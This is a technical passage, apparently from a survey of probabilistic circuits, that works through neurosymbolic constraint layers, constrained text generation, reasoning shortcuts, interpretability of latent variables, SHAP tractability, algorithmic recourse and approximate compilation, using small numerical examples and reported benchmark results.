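*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* proposes a more careful method based on tensor trains, a kind of circuit that computes a function by multiplying a chain of matrices, one for each variable. The method multiplies the tensor trains for the separate statements and compresses the intermediate results to keep the matrices small. On six tasks, its estimates of the probability that a constraint holds were orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods. But a compressed circuit only approximates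 the values 0 and 1, so an invalid board may get a value slightly different from 0. This may be accurate enough for training, but the structural guarantee no longer holds.

### Constraints that depend on other variables

Whether an assignment is valid can depend on the situation. Suppose the five road segments form one district of a larger city. C alone is not a valid path for a driver who crosses from the start to the destination, but C, A–E and A–B–D are all valid for a driver who leaves the district at the station.

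Conditional PSDDs can represent a distribution over paths through a road network, given the entry and exit points. As Darwiche describes them, they divide the variables into two groups, here the entry and exit points in one and the road segments in the other. An SDD over the entry and exit points selects a PSDD over the segments. The selected PSDDs can share nodes, so the circuit need not duplicate those nodes for each case. For any parameters, a path that does not connect the given entry and exit has probability zero.

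A conditional PSDD represents only the probability of a path given its entry and exit, so another part of the model has to supply the probabilities of the entries and exits. This division lets a modeler compile the rules for a district separately from those for the rest of the city.

### Neural networks that supply the parameters

In a conditional PSDD, a few discrete variables determine which parameters apply. If the input is a photograph, there are far too many possible inputs to list the parameters for each, but a neural network can compute the parameters from the photograph.

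Suppose a network estimates from a photograph which of three workshops a machine is in. An ordinary final layer gives each workshop label its own probability and treats the labels as independent. If the probabilities are .45, .40 and .30, each label is more likely to be false than true, so the network predicts that the machine is in none of the workshops.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace this final layer with a pair of circuits. One represents a distribution q over the labels, with parameters from the network. The other is a compiled constraint c, which equals 1 for valid labels and 0 for all others. The layer multiplies the two and divides by the total:

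p(labels | photograph) = q(labels | photograph) × c(labels) / Z(photograph)

For the three valid locations, the products are

- first workshop: .45 × .60 × .70 = .189
- second workshop: .55 × .40 × .70 = .154
- third workshop: .55 × .60 × .30 = .099

Their total Z is .442, so the probabilities become .43, .35 and .22, and the prediction is the first workshop.

As with other products of circuits, computing Z is fast if the two circuits split their variables in compatible ways. A mixture of distributions with independent labels is compatible with every decomposable constraint circuit. Ahmed and colleagues also describe a single-circuit version, in which the network directly computes the weights of the compiled constraint (α and β in the workshop example).

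The guarantee holds for any upstream network because the network does not affect c. An untrained network, or one given a misleading photograph, may produce absurd values for q, but the layer still multiplies every invalid combination by 0. The formula also requires Z to be positive, which holds if the network's outputs pass through sigmoid or softmax functions. These functions are never exactly 0, although very small values can round to 0 on a computer.

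Ahmed and colleagues often choose the labels by applying the MPE algorithm to circuits that are not deterministic. The result may not be the most probable assignment, but it still satisfies the constraint, because every subcircuit with a positive coefficient corresponds to a valid assignment.

Their most striking result concerns paths across maps from the computer game Warcraft II. From an image of the map, the network has to mark the cheapest path between two corners of a 12-by-12 grid. All three versions in the table use the same image-recognition network, ResNet-18:

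| Final layer | Valid paths | Exactly the reference path | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent labels | 56.9% | 55.0% | 97.7% |
| independent labels, with a penalty in training | 61.2% | 59.4% | 97.7% |
| semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 78.2% | 96.3% |

The penalty, called the semantic loss, falls as the probability that the network's labels satisfy the constraint rises. In the workshop example, that probability is .442. The penalty applies only during training, so it cannot guarantee that the labels for new maps will satisfy the constraint. The new layer has slightly fewer correct labels because a valid path that differs from the reference usually differs in many cells, whereas the ordinary network often misses a single cell and leaves a gap.

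A prediction can satisfy the constraints and still be wrong. In another test, the network had to predict how people rank four types of sushi from their ranking of six others. With the new layer, every prediction was a proper ranking, but only 20.8 per cent were correct, compared with 1.0 per cent when predicting each label independently. Ahmed and colleagues also ran twelve classification tasks in which some categories contain others, comparing their layer with an existing method that also guarantees consistency. Their layer predicted the complete set of labels correctly significantly more often on eleven of the tasks. Since neither method ever violated the constraints, the advantage must come from something else, such as the correlations between labels that the circuit can represent.

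### Soft rules, continuous variables and larger problems

A hard constraint suits only rules without exceptions. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, compile ontologies, which formally describe the concepts in a field and how they relate. In their example, a network extracts from biographies which musicians influenced each other. In the ontology, only artists can influence artists, and a record label is not an artist. With a semantic probabilistic layer, the network can never report that a label influenced a band. They also train networks with the semantic loss, which tolerates imprecise knowledge. In the workshop example, a network trained this way could still learn to report machines on the truck, while the hard constraint always excludes them.

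*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) extends the hard guarantee to continuous variables. Its layer restricts a polynomial density to a region described by linear inequalities and computes the total by exact integration. For example, let t be a vehicle's position across a road, from 0 to 1, with an obstacle between .4 and .6. Suppose the network outputs a density proportional to 1 + t. The integral of 1 + t is .48 to the left of the obstacle and .72 to the right. Dividing by the total of 1.2 gives a probability of .4 for passing on the left, .6 for passing on the right, and 0 for a collision. These probabilities are correct only if the obstacle is where the inequalities place it.

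A third extension drops the circuit to handle larger problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) processes the variables one at a time in an order the user chooses. A compilation step first works out which values of each variable leave a solution for the later ones. The layer then keeps the network's most probable value if it is allowed, and otherwise adjusts the probabilities as little as necessary to make an allowed value the most probable. The final assignment always satisfies the constraint.

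This procedure does not look for the most probable valid assignment. If the three workshops have probabilities .45, .40 and .30, it first accepts "not in the first" and then "not in the second", which leaves only the third. The third is a valid location, but the semantic probabilistic layer gives it the lowest probability of the three (.22). A network may learn to avoid such cases in training, and representing the location as a single variable with three values would avoid this one.

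On Warcraft maps with a 30-by-30 grid, all of CASPER's paths were valid but only 12.1 per cent were optimal. For the plain network, 6.4 per cent were valid and 5.1 per cent were optimal. The semantic probabilistic layer ran out of time on these maps, and even on the 12-by-12 grid for which Ahmed and colleagues had reported results. The two findings are compatible, because Konathala and colleagues set a limit of five seconds per training example and encoded the paths differently. CASPER does not avoid the computational burden of compilation in all cases either, since its worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of interacting variables.

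Konathala and colleagues also separated the effect of the CASPER layer from the effect of training with it. On the smaller maps, adding the layer to an already trained network produced 78.3 per cent optimal paths, almost as many as using it both during and after training (78.7 per cent). Training with the layer and then removing it produced 57.8 per cent, slightly below the plain network. Nearly all of the benefit came from enforcing the constraint at the end, and the network learned little from training with the layer.

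### Constrained text generation

A user may want a language model to write a text that contains a certain word or stays within a certain length. The model writes one token at a time, so a choice that looks good now can make the constraint impossible to satisfy later. The correct probability of the next token takes this into account:

p(next token | text so far, constraint) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(constraint | text so far, next token)

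The sign ∝ means "proportional to". A language model computes the first factor directly, but the second is a sum over all possible continuations, which are too many to add up. GeLaTo (2023) and its successor Ctrl-G (2024) replace the language model in this factor with a hidden Markov model trained on text generated by the language model. Ctrl-G expresses the constraint as a finite automaton, which moves between a limited number of states as it processes the text, such as "the word has appeared" and "the word has not appeared yet". Combining the automaton's states with the hidden states of the Markov model gives a circuit that computes the second factor exactly for the Markov model.

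Suppose the text so far is "The machine", two more words remain, and one of them must be "failed". The table uses invented numbers to compare the correct calculation with the one that uses a hidden Markov model:

| Next word | Probability from the language model | Chance of satisfying the constraint: correct | Chance of satisfying the constraint: Markov model | Result: correct | Result: with the Markov model |
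|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has | .7 | .1 | .3 | .26 | .57 |
| suddenly | .2 | .5 | .3 | .37 | .16 |
| failed | .1 | 1 | 1 | .37 | .27 |

If the next word is "has" or "suddenly", any second word other than "failed" has zero probability of satisfying the constraint. Multiplying the language model's probability for that word by zero excludes it, however much the language model favors it. The finished text therefore always contains "failed", even though the Markov model's estimates are poor. Konathala and colleagues count Ctrl-G among the methods whose outputs always satisfy the constraint. The guarantee requires that a valid continuation exists and that both models give it a positive probability.

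How natural the text sounds depends on the approximation. In the table, the Markov model more than doubles the probability of "has" because it overestimates how often "failed" follows. A Markov model that predicts the language model's continuations better would bring the last two columns closer together. The guarantee covers only what the automaton checks, so "The machine never failed" passes because it contains the required word, even though it may be the opposite of what the user meant.

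More recent work applies the same division to other kinds of generation. *Grab a Coffee* (2026) applies it to discrete diffusion models, which can fill in several positions of a text at once. It compiles the objective separately from the model of how positions depend on each other, and then uses one algorithm for both hard constraints and softer preferences. *CircuitSynth* (2026) generates synthetic data from plans, using a PSDD trained on plans from a large language model. The PSDD excludes impossible plans, such as one in which a person has a manufacturer. A separate step puts the plan into words, so the guarantee does not cover the sentences.

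### Correct answers from wrong symbols

All these guarantees concern relations between symbols, so a network can satisfy them and still attach a symbol to the wrong thing in the world. Ahmed and colleagues trained their networks on labels for the variables in the constraint. In many other applications, the training data contain only a final answer that follows from those variables, and the network has to learn the symbols without labels for them. It may then learn a reasoning shortcut, which produces the right answers from the wrong symbols.

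Suppose each of a machine's two parts has a lamp that is red if the part has failed and green if it works. From a photograph, a network computes the states of both parts, and a compiled constraint derives whether the two states are the same. The training data contain only this last answer. A network that takes red to mean "works" and green to mean "failed" gets every answer right:

| Lamps | Correct reading | Swapped reading | Same state? |
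|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | failed, failed | works, works | yes |
| red, green | failed, works | works, failed | no |
| green, red | works, failed | failed, works | no |
| green, green | works, works | failed, failed | yes |

Both readings satisfy the constraint perfectly and have the same likelihood, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish them. But under the swapped reading, the circuit always gives the wrong answer about whether the first part has failed. It computes that answer exactly, but from symbols that mean the opposite of their names.

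The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In this example, labeling one photograph of a red lamp "failed" rules out the swapped reading, provided the network treats all red lamps alike. In applications with many concepts, such labels can be expensive to collect.

A second training task can also help, but only if it treats the confused symbols differently. Suppose the data also record whether the machine has stopped, which happens whenever at least one part has failed. For two red lamps, the swapped reading predicts that the machine is running, but the data show that it has stopped. A record of whether exactly one part has failed would not help, because both readings predict the same value.

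The number of readings that fit the data also depends on the network's design. If the network processes the whole photograph at once, it can map each of the four lamp combinations to either of two pairs of states, so 2⁴ = 16 readings fit. If it processes each lamp separately, only the correct and the swapped reading fit. Requiring the network to reconstruct the photograph from its symbols excludes readings that lose information, such as one that gives the same states for two red lamps as for two green ones. It does not exclude the swapped reading, because the colors are just as easy to recover from it.

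If none of these remedies is available, training several networks can at least reveal the problem. If the networks are rewarded for fitting the data while differing in the symbols they predict, some will map red to "failed" and others to "works", and their average probability for a failure will be near one half. That average shows the user that the training data have not settled what the lamps mean, though it does not identify the correct reading.

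## Whether a fixed structure makes a circuit interpretable

"Interpretable" can mean that each part of a circuit has a meaning, that a person can follow the whole circuit, or that a program can answer questions about the circuit's behavior exactly. The two-part machine circuit is interpretable in all three senses. Larger circuits, and circuits learned from data, are often interpretable in only one or two.

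### What a parameter refers to

In a compiled circuit, as Choi and colleagues point out, parameters such as θ(b₁|a₁) have specific interpretations, which they inherit from the Bayesian network.

The parameters of a learned sum-product network do not inherit such meaning. Suppose an algorithm learns the machine circuit, without its age indicators, from records that omit the age. The root still adds two children, one with weight .1 and failure rates of .1, the other with weight .9 and failure rates of .2.

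Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016), in *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks*, describe two ways to read such a sum: as a weighted average of two distributions, and as the result of summing out a latent variable Z that picks one of the two children. On the second reading, .1 and .9 are the probabilities of Z = 1 and Z = 2. The circuit doesn't specify what these states stand for. They could be new and old machines, two suppliers, or groups that have no name.

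Even the numbering of the states is arbitrary. If we write the two children in the opposite order, Z = 1 has probability .9 and describes the less reliable machines, but every answer about the parts stays the same, so no data can distinguish the two numberings. Ten sum nodes with four children each allow 24¹⁰ numberings, about 63 trillion. The choice of numbering is harmless if people describe a state by its failure rates, but "state 1" may refer to different groups in two training runs.

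The groups themselves can also be ambiguous. These two settings give the same probability to every combination of part states:

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of machines in group 1 | .1 | .5 |
| Failure rate of each part, group 1 | .1 | .16 |
| Failure rate of each part, group 2 | .2 | .22 |
| First part fails | .19 | .19 |
| Both parts fail | .037 | .037 |
| Group 1, given that both parts fail | .027 | .346 |

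The first setting describes a small group of reliable machines, and the second describes two equal groups that hardly differ. Records of these two parts cannot distinguish the settings. Records of a third part usually could, though they could not determine how the groups are numbered. In a large circuit, some states may also add almost nothing to the model, as Shao and Liu's image experiments suggest.

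### Latent variables that the data do not fully determine

Multiplying each child of a sum node by an indicator for the matching state makes the node's latent variable explicit. *Sum-Product Network Decompilation* (2019) explains that the indicators switch the children on and off, so each child can be read as a distribution conditional on a state. Poon and Domingos proposed this construction, but Peharz and colleagues found that it can leave the model incomplete.

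Suppose the root of a circuit chooses between two groups of machines, and only the second group has a further sum node that chooses between two subgroups. The model then gives no subgroup probabilities for machines in the first group, and the root is no longer smooth because only one of its children contains the subgroup variable. Peharz and colleagues add a "twin" sum node to supply the missing probabilities, using any non-negative weights that add up to one. They prove that each weight of an original sum node is then the conditional probability of a latent state, given that the choices higher up lead to that node.

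The weights of a learned circuit therefore have an exact probabilistic meaning, even if nobody can name the states. But the twin's weights come from the modeler, not the data, and can affect explanations. Suppose that, for a given record, the first group has probability .4 and the two subgroups of the second have .3 each. Equal twin weights split the first group's .4 into two combinations of .2, so the most probable combination of latent states, at .3, lies in the second group.

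The usual MPE algorithm, applied to the original circuit, picks the first group instead. Ignoring the twin is equivalent to setting one of its weights to 1, which leaves the .4 undivided. Peharz and colleagues call this preference for shallower parts of the circuit "low-depth bias". A program that explains records by their most probable latent states can give explanations that depend on weights with no effect on the probability of any observation.

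### Named parameters after training for one query

A named parameter can also fail to match the quantity it names. The two settings in the discussion of discriminative training gave new machines different failure rates, .1 and .4, but identical predictions of a machine's age from both parts. Training could not distinguish the settings because the odds that a machine is new, given the two parts, were the same in both.

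In the original setting, a failed part multiplies these odds by .1/.2 = 1/2, and a working part multiplies them by .9/.8 = 9/8, so the odds with a failed part are 4/9 of the odds with a working one. In the alternative setting, the factors are .4/.6 = 2/3 and .6/.4 = 3/2, and their ratio is also 4/9. The odds for a machine with two working parts are 9/64 in both settings. Labeled examples determine these values, but many pairs of failure rates produce them.

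The parameter has the same formal role in either setting. Querying the second circuit for the failure rate of the first part in new machines returns .4, the value of θ(b₁|a₁). But training for this one query never tested whether four in ten real new machines have this fault. A modeler who wants to read the parameters as frequencies can fix the known ones in advance, or train on the joint distribution as well.

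Another option is to stop treating the parameters as frequencies. Liang and Van den Broeck (2019), in *Learning Logistic Circuits*, prove that if a deterministic circuit uses the same structure for both classes, replacing its probabilities with log-ratios like those above gives the same classifier. Their logistic circuits learn such weights directly. For a given input, the weights on the active edges of a logical circuit are added up, and a sigmoid converts the total into a probability. In their example, weights of −5.8, 2.3, 3.9 and 1.5 add up to 1.9, which gives a probability of 87 per cent.

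For a fixed structure, training these weights is a convex problem, so every local optimum is also a global one. Each node also corresponds to a logical sentence about the inputs, such as "the first part has failed and the second works", although its symbols may be bound to the wrong things. A single weight still may not mean much on its own. For example, adding 1 to the weights for both "failed" and "works" and subtracting 1 from the constant term changes no prediction. Liang and Van den Broeck note that in ordinary logistic regression written as a circuit, fixing one weight in each pair at 0 prevents this.

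### How much of a circuit a person can follow

A machine with thirty parts needs a circuit of 184 edges, which a patient person could read because the same small pattern repeats thirty times. The circuit that Darwiche compiled for images of 20 by 20 pixels has 224 million entries, too many for anyone to read, but one can still understand the simple model of rectangles behind it. People who use a compiled circuit can study the Bayesian network and trust the compiler to translate it correctly.

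A learned circuit usually has no smaller model behind it. Liang and Van den Broeck compared classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic circuit | 99.4% | 182,000 |
| RAT-SPN, a sum-product network | 98.1% | 8,500,000 |
| Neural network with five layers | 99.3% | 2,411,000 |

The logistic circuit is by far the smallest of the three, but reading its parameters at one per second would still take about 50 hours. Reading those of the sum-product network would take 98 days. Peharz describes probabilistic circuits as a hybrid of graphical models and neural networks, but large learned circuits are closer to neural networks in readability.

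Determinism makes a single answer easier to follow, because only one complete subcircuit is active for a complete record. For a machine with 30 parts, a reader needs to check only 31 weights, one for the age and one for each part. Without determinism, the result may not come from a single subcircuit.

Liang and Van den Broeck explain an image's classification in a similar way. They find the feature that contributes most to the result and mark the pixels that appear in its logical sentence. They show this for one digit and one T-shirt, but do not test whether such pictures help people predict or correct the classifier's mistakes.

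### Expected predictions and feature attribution

Programs can answer some questions about circuits that are far too large to read. One such question asks for the expected prediction, which is the average output of a model when some of its inputs are unknown. If the model is a circuit's own conditional probability, and the same circuit supplies the probabilities of the unknown inputs, this average is just another conditional probability. Suppose the first part has failed and nobody has inspected the second. The second fails with probability .195, so the average prediction that the machine is new is

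.195 × 1/37 + .805 × 1/17 = .053

This is the probability that the machine is new given only the first failure, and computing it takes two passes. When a separate circuit supplies the predictions, the average is tractable if the two circuits share a vtree, as with any other product of two circuits.

SHAP scores combine many expected predictions into one number per feature, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a gain among players. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) considers revealing the features one at a time and defines a feature's score as the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders.

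For example, suppose a machine stops if at least one part has failed. The parts fail independently, the first with probability .1 and the second with .3. A machine has stopped with its first part failed and its second part working. The output is 1 for "stopped" and 0 otherwise:

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | .37 |
| first part has failed | 1 |
| second part works | .1 |
| both | 1 |

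Revealing the first part adds .63 if done first and .9 if done second, so its score is the mean, .765. Revealing that the second part works changes the output by −.27 if done first and 0 if done second, so its score is −.135. The scores add up to .63, the difference between the actual output and the average output.

With thirty features there are about a billion sets of known features, but the scores do not require computing each expected output separately. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, if the features are independent, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing expected predictions without evidence, up to polynomial factors. Let vₖ be the sum of the expected outputs over all sets of k known features. For any z > 0, they replace the probability p of each feature's actual value with (p + z)/(1 + z) and compute the new expected output E_z. Then, for n binary features,

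v₀ + v₁z + … + vₙzⁿ = (1 + z)ⁿ E_z

At z = 1, the example's probabilities .1 and .7 become .55 and .85. The expected output is 1 − .45 × .85 = .6175, and four times this is 2.47, which equals v₀ + v₁ + v₂ = .37 + 1.1 + 1. Computing the expected output at enough different values of z determines every vₖ. To score one feature, the algorithm repeats this procedure on the remaining features, once for each value of that feature. With thirty features, scoring them all takes 1,800 expected predictions.

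Each of these takes a single pass if the classifier is a deterministic and decomposable logical circuit, because one can replace the indicators with the features' probabilities. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) uses the same sums over sets of equal size to derive a polynomial-time algorithm for such circuits. Neither property is enough by itself, according to *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020). The proof reduces counting the inputs that the classifier accepts to computing SHAP scores. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, and if all inputs are equally likely, one can calculate the count from that average. Counting these inputs is #P-hard for circuits that have only one of the two properties.

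A model's readability therefore does not determine whether exact answers can be computed efficiently. A logistic regression with thirty weights fits on half a page, but Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing exact SHAP scores for logistic regression is #P-hard even with independent features. For a deterministic and decomposable circuit with millions of edges, the same scores can be computed in polynomial time.

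This positive result requires the features to be independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that SHAP becomes intractable even for trivial classifiers if the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, as they do in the machine network. For example, if a classifier just reports the machine's age, and the age is not among the known features, the expected output is the probability of that age given the known parts. A circuit can compute any one of these probabilities in two passes, but each is a fraction with its own denominator, so the shortcut for independent features no longer applies.

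Computing SHAP is also #P-hard when the training data themselves are used as the distribution. So a popular algorithm for decision trees, presented as exact and fast, cannot be repaired to run in polynomial time unless some widely believed conjectures are false. In practice, users often assume that features are independent, and their scores then average over combinations of features that may never occur.

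### Sufficient explanations

A sufficient explanation is a set of feature values that fixes the decision regardless of the other features. In the last example, "the first part has failed" is sufficient for the machine to stop. For a deterministic and decomposable logical circuit, one can check a proposed set in one pass by fixing its values and computing the share of the remaining inputs that lead to the same decision. The set is sufficient if this share is 1. To find an explanation with no superfluous features, one can start with all the features and try removing each in turn, leaving it out if the rest are still sufficient. This takes one check per feature.

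Finding the smallest sufficient explanation is NP-hard, even for these circuits. Suppose a classifier rejects a machine if its failed parts exactly match one of several listed combinations, and accepts all others. A small circuit can represent this rule as a decision tree. For a machine whose parts all work, a set of working parts guarantees acceptance exactly when it includes at least one part from every listed combination. Finding the smallest such set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

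A probabilistic circuit raises a further difficulty when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a dealer offers a warranty whenever the predicted probability that a machine is new is at least .1. If the first part works and the second is unknown, the expected prediction is .09/.81 = .111, so the dealer offers the warranty. But the prediction is .123 if the second part works and .059 if it has failed. "The first part works" is therefore not a sufficient explanation, because inspecting the second part could reverse the decision, and there is a 19 per cent chance that it would.

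In the machine network, checking all possible results of further inspections is easy even with many parts, because each part multiplies the odds by its own factor and one can take the worst value of each part separately. Other circuits may not allow this shortcut, even though they compute every expected prediction of this kind exactly.

### Proposing changes to another classifier's input

Circuits can also help explain another model's decisions. If a bank's classifier rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know which changes would lead to acceptance. Researchers call such a set of changes algorithmic recourse. The changes should reverse the decision, keep fixed attributes such as age at application the same, and result in a profile that a real person could plausibly have.

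Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, use sum-product networks to measure plausibility. They train one circuit on accepted people and another on rejected people. Then they search the profiles that the classifier accepts and the constraints allow for the one with the highest probability under the first circuit. Finding the best profile exactly takes too much computation, so they train a neural network to propose changes and improve each proposal with a local search. The circuits provide exact probabilities and gradients for training, but the search is approximate.

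They compared this method, PAR, with several others on census records and two sets of credit data. LiCE, the closest competitor, also uses a sum-product network but solves an optimization problem for each person:

| Data | Proposals that reverse the decision: PAR | LiCE | Features changed: PAR | LiCE | Seconds: PAR | LiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 98.5% | 92.0% | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 17.7 |
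| German Credit | 100% | 99.1% | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 99.2% | 6.1% | 2.2 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 122.5 |

All of PAR's proposals also left the fixed attributes unchanged. But its results are not directly comparable with those of the other methods. PAR divides continuous features into intervals and uses a classifier and circuits for the resulting categories, whereas the other methods use the original values and their own models. PAR's better plausibility scores are therefore little evidence that its proposals are more plausible, because the probability of an interval and the density at a point are different quantities. The times for the other methods also come from a separate set of measurements.

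Later in 2026, *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, by Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, tested LiCE on Give Me Some Credit again. All of LiCE's proposals reversed the decision, compared with 6.1 per cent in the earlier test. The difference suggests that these results depend heavily on the experimental setup.

Their new method produces a distribution over many proposals instead of searching for one. It starts from the circuit for accepted people and multiplies the probability of each profile by a factor that shrinks with the number and size of the changes. The penalties for changes add up across features, so this factor is a product with one term per feature. The method can therefore build the factor into the input nodes and adjust the weights of the sum nodes in one upward pass. The graph stays the same, and the resulting circuit represents the new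 distribution exactly.

Suppose an applicant has irregular work and high debt, and each change halves a profile's probability before rescaling. With invented numbers for the accepted applicants, this gives:

| Proposed profile | Changes | Share of accepted applicants | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steady work, low debt | 2 | .585 | ¼ | .394 |
| irregular work, low debt | 1 | .245 | ½ | .330 |
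| steady work, high debt | 1 | .135 | ½ | .182 |
| irregular work, high debt | 0 | .035 | 1 | .094 |

The program draws profiles from the last column and discards those that the classifier rejects or that violate known causal rules. It then uses clustering to select a few representative proposals from the rest. On average, 18.5 per cent of the samples passed both checks on Adult, 18.1 per cent on German Credit and 71.1 per cent on Give Me Some Credit. With up to 10,000 samples per person, everyone received at least one proposal that met all the requirements. Sabu and colleagues warn that stricter constraints could leave too few usable samples.

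The method returned between 1.8 and 3.4 distinct sets of changed features per person, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 for LiCE. Its proposals were more plausible on average than LiCE's on the two credit datasets but less plausible on Adult, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that the method had the best average on all three. The same circuit generated the proposals and scored their plausibility, which favors the method.

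In both methods, the circuit explains a decision through its model of the data but does not make the classifier transparent. An experiment with PAR shows how much a model of the data can differ from the classifier. Sabu and colleagues trained the proposal network only to produce plausible accepted profiles, without feedback from the classifier. Its proposals reversed the decision in 87 per cent of cases on Adult, but in only 18 per cent on Give Me Some Credit and 5 per cent on German Credit.

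A successful proposal also does not show which change affected the classifier's decision. Suppose the bank's classifier uses only debt. It accepts the first two profiles in the table, and 54 per cent of the accepted samples (.394 out of .724) include steady work as well as lower debt. The change of work is plausible under the circuit because it is common among accepted applicants, but it has no effect on the decision. PAR's local search would remove this unnecessary change by querying the classifier again, which provides information that the circuit does not contain.

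## Errors that exact inference leaves in place

Suppose the machine circuit's parameters come from the records of one depot, where one machine in ten is new. Across the whole company, half of all machines are new. The failure rates are the same everywhere. After the first part of a machine fails, an engineer asks how likely it is that the machine is new:

- the circuit's answer: .1 × .1 / (.1 × .1 + .9 × .2) = .01/.19 = .053
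- the correct answer: .5 × .1 / (.5 × .1 + .5 × .2) = .05/.15 = .333

The circuit's arithmetic is right, so the difference of .28 is model error, the gap between what a model implies and what is true. Inference error is the gap between what a program returns and what its model implies. A sampling program with the correct share of new machines might return .30 after a short run. More samples would shrink its inference error of .033, but more computation would not reduce the circuit's model error. More records from the same depot would not help either, since they would only confirm the figure of .1.

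Peharz connects exact inference with decision theory, where the best decision is the one with the lowest expected loss. Someone who knows the true joint distribution and computes with it exactly will always find that decision. Suppose a warranty claim costs $10 to file and pays $50 if the machine is new. An owner who relies on the circuit's answer expects a payment of $2.63 and doesn't file, which is a mistake because the correct expected payment is $16.67.

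The same wrong parameter affects other queries less. The circuit computes the first part's overall failure rate as .19 instead of .15, but its failure rate in new machines as .1, which is correct, so checking only the second answer would not reveal the error. If the error is in the graph, new parameters may not fix it, although testing units can compensate for some graph errors in the query they were trained on.

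Exact inference makes errors easier to trace. If a correctly programmed circuit predicts badly, the fault must be in the model or its inputs. With an approximate algorithm, a developer also has to check whether the approximation caused the error.

### Approximate compilation

When a network is too dense to compile exactly, one can compile an approximation to it. Lowd and Domingos (2010), in *Approximate Inference by Compilation to Arithmetic Circuits*, replaced intractable networks with small circuits and queried those circuits exactly. Inference adds no error, but the answers are still approximate for the original network because the circuit's distribution differs from the network's.

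Lowd and Domingos used WinMine to learn networks from eight datasets: KDD Cup, Plants, Audio, Jester, Netflix, MSWeb, Book and EachMovie. Exact compilers ran out of memory on all eight networks. They tried two ways of finding a smaller structure. One simplified the network's probability tables and compiled the result. The other drew 100,000 samples from the network and ran their 2008 learning algorithm on them, with a limit of 100,000 edges. Learning from samples gave the better approximation every time.

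The KL divergence between network and circuit ranged from .07 nats for KDD Cup to 11.12 for EachMovie. At 11.12 nats, the network assigns a typical record about 67,000 times the probability that the circuit does. Lowd and Domingos first considered a method that keeps every record's log probability within a constant factor of its true value. But the factors it could guarantee were in the hundreds or thousands, so they minimized the average divergence instead.

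They then compared three ways of setting the parameters:

- AC2-F draws a million samples from the network and sets the parameters by counting, once for all queries.
- AC2-V fits the parameters again for each new set of evidence, by minimizing the KL divergence from the circuit to the network. This measure barely penalizes a circuit that misses some of the likely outcomes.
- AC2-G also fits them for each set of evidence, but uses Gibbs sampling in the network to estimate the frequencies that the circuit should match.

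The table compares them with Gibbs sampling alone and with two other standard approximations. Loopy belief propagation sends messages between neighboring variables as if the graph had no loops, and mean field treats all variables as independent.

| Method | Seconds per query, fastest to slowest dataset |
|---|---|
| AC2-F | .02 |
| Mean field | .03 to .34 |
| Loopy belief propagation | .05 to 1.4 |
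| Gibbs sampling | 2.5 to 11 |
| AC2-G | 11 to 29 |
| AC2-V | 2,741 to 10,204 |

AC2-F was usually more accurate than the three standard methods, especially with little evidence. AC2-G beat all three on every dataset. The test put Gibbs sampling at a disadvantage because the methods had to estimate the joint probability of many variables at once, and Gibbs sampling gives a very low estimate to a combination that never appears in its samples. With ten times as many samples, Gibbs sampling overtook AC2-G on KDD Cup and Plants when there was a lot of evidence, but was then much slower.

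Because AC2-V and AC2-G choose new parameters for each set of evidence, their answers can be incoherent, like those of a testing circuit.

AC2-F keeps one distribution, but that distribution can be unreliable after rare evidence. Lowd and Domingos prove that the KL divergence given some evidence is at most the overall divergence divided by the probability of that evidence. For example, suppose one machine in a thousand has been in a flood. After a flood, the first part fails with probability .9, but the circuit puts this probability at .1, and everything else in the circuit is correct. The overall divergence is only .0018 nats, but the divergence given a flood is 1.76 nats, which is a thousand times as large and equals the theorem's bound.

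A general method that keeps every marginal within a fixed factor of its true value is unlikely to be fast. Leland and Choi note that finding a small circuit with marginals this accurate is NP-hard, because approximating marginals to within a factor is NP-hard for Bayesian networks.

All these tests used samples from the WinMine networks to compare the circuits with those networks. The tests did not measure how far the networks were from the original data.

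### Unfamiliar data

A model that was accurate at first can become wrong when its inputs change. The machine circuit will return an age for any machine, even one whose make is newer than the records. Ideally, a program would detect such cases and warn the user.

Sum-product networks seemed able to recognize inputs unlike their training data. In a section titled "SPNs know what they don't know", *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks* (2018) reports on a circuit trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The circuit gave clearly different likelihoods to MNIST digits and to images from two other collections, one of them SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. A comparable score from an ordinary neural network hardly separated the MNIST digits from the other images.

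Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, trained a circuit to classify the digits in SVHN and then showed it unrelated images. They tried to detect these images using the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is high when the circuit is unsure of the class. A threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the SVHN images flagged only 24 per cent of the images from LSUN, a collection of scenes.

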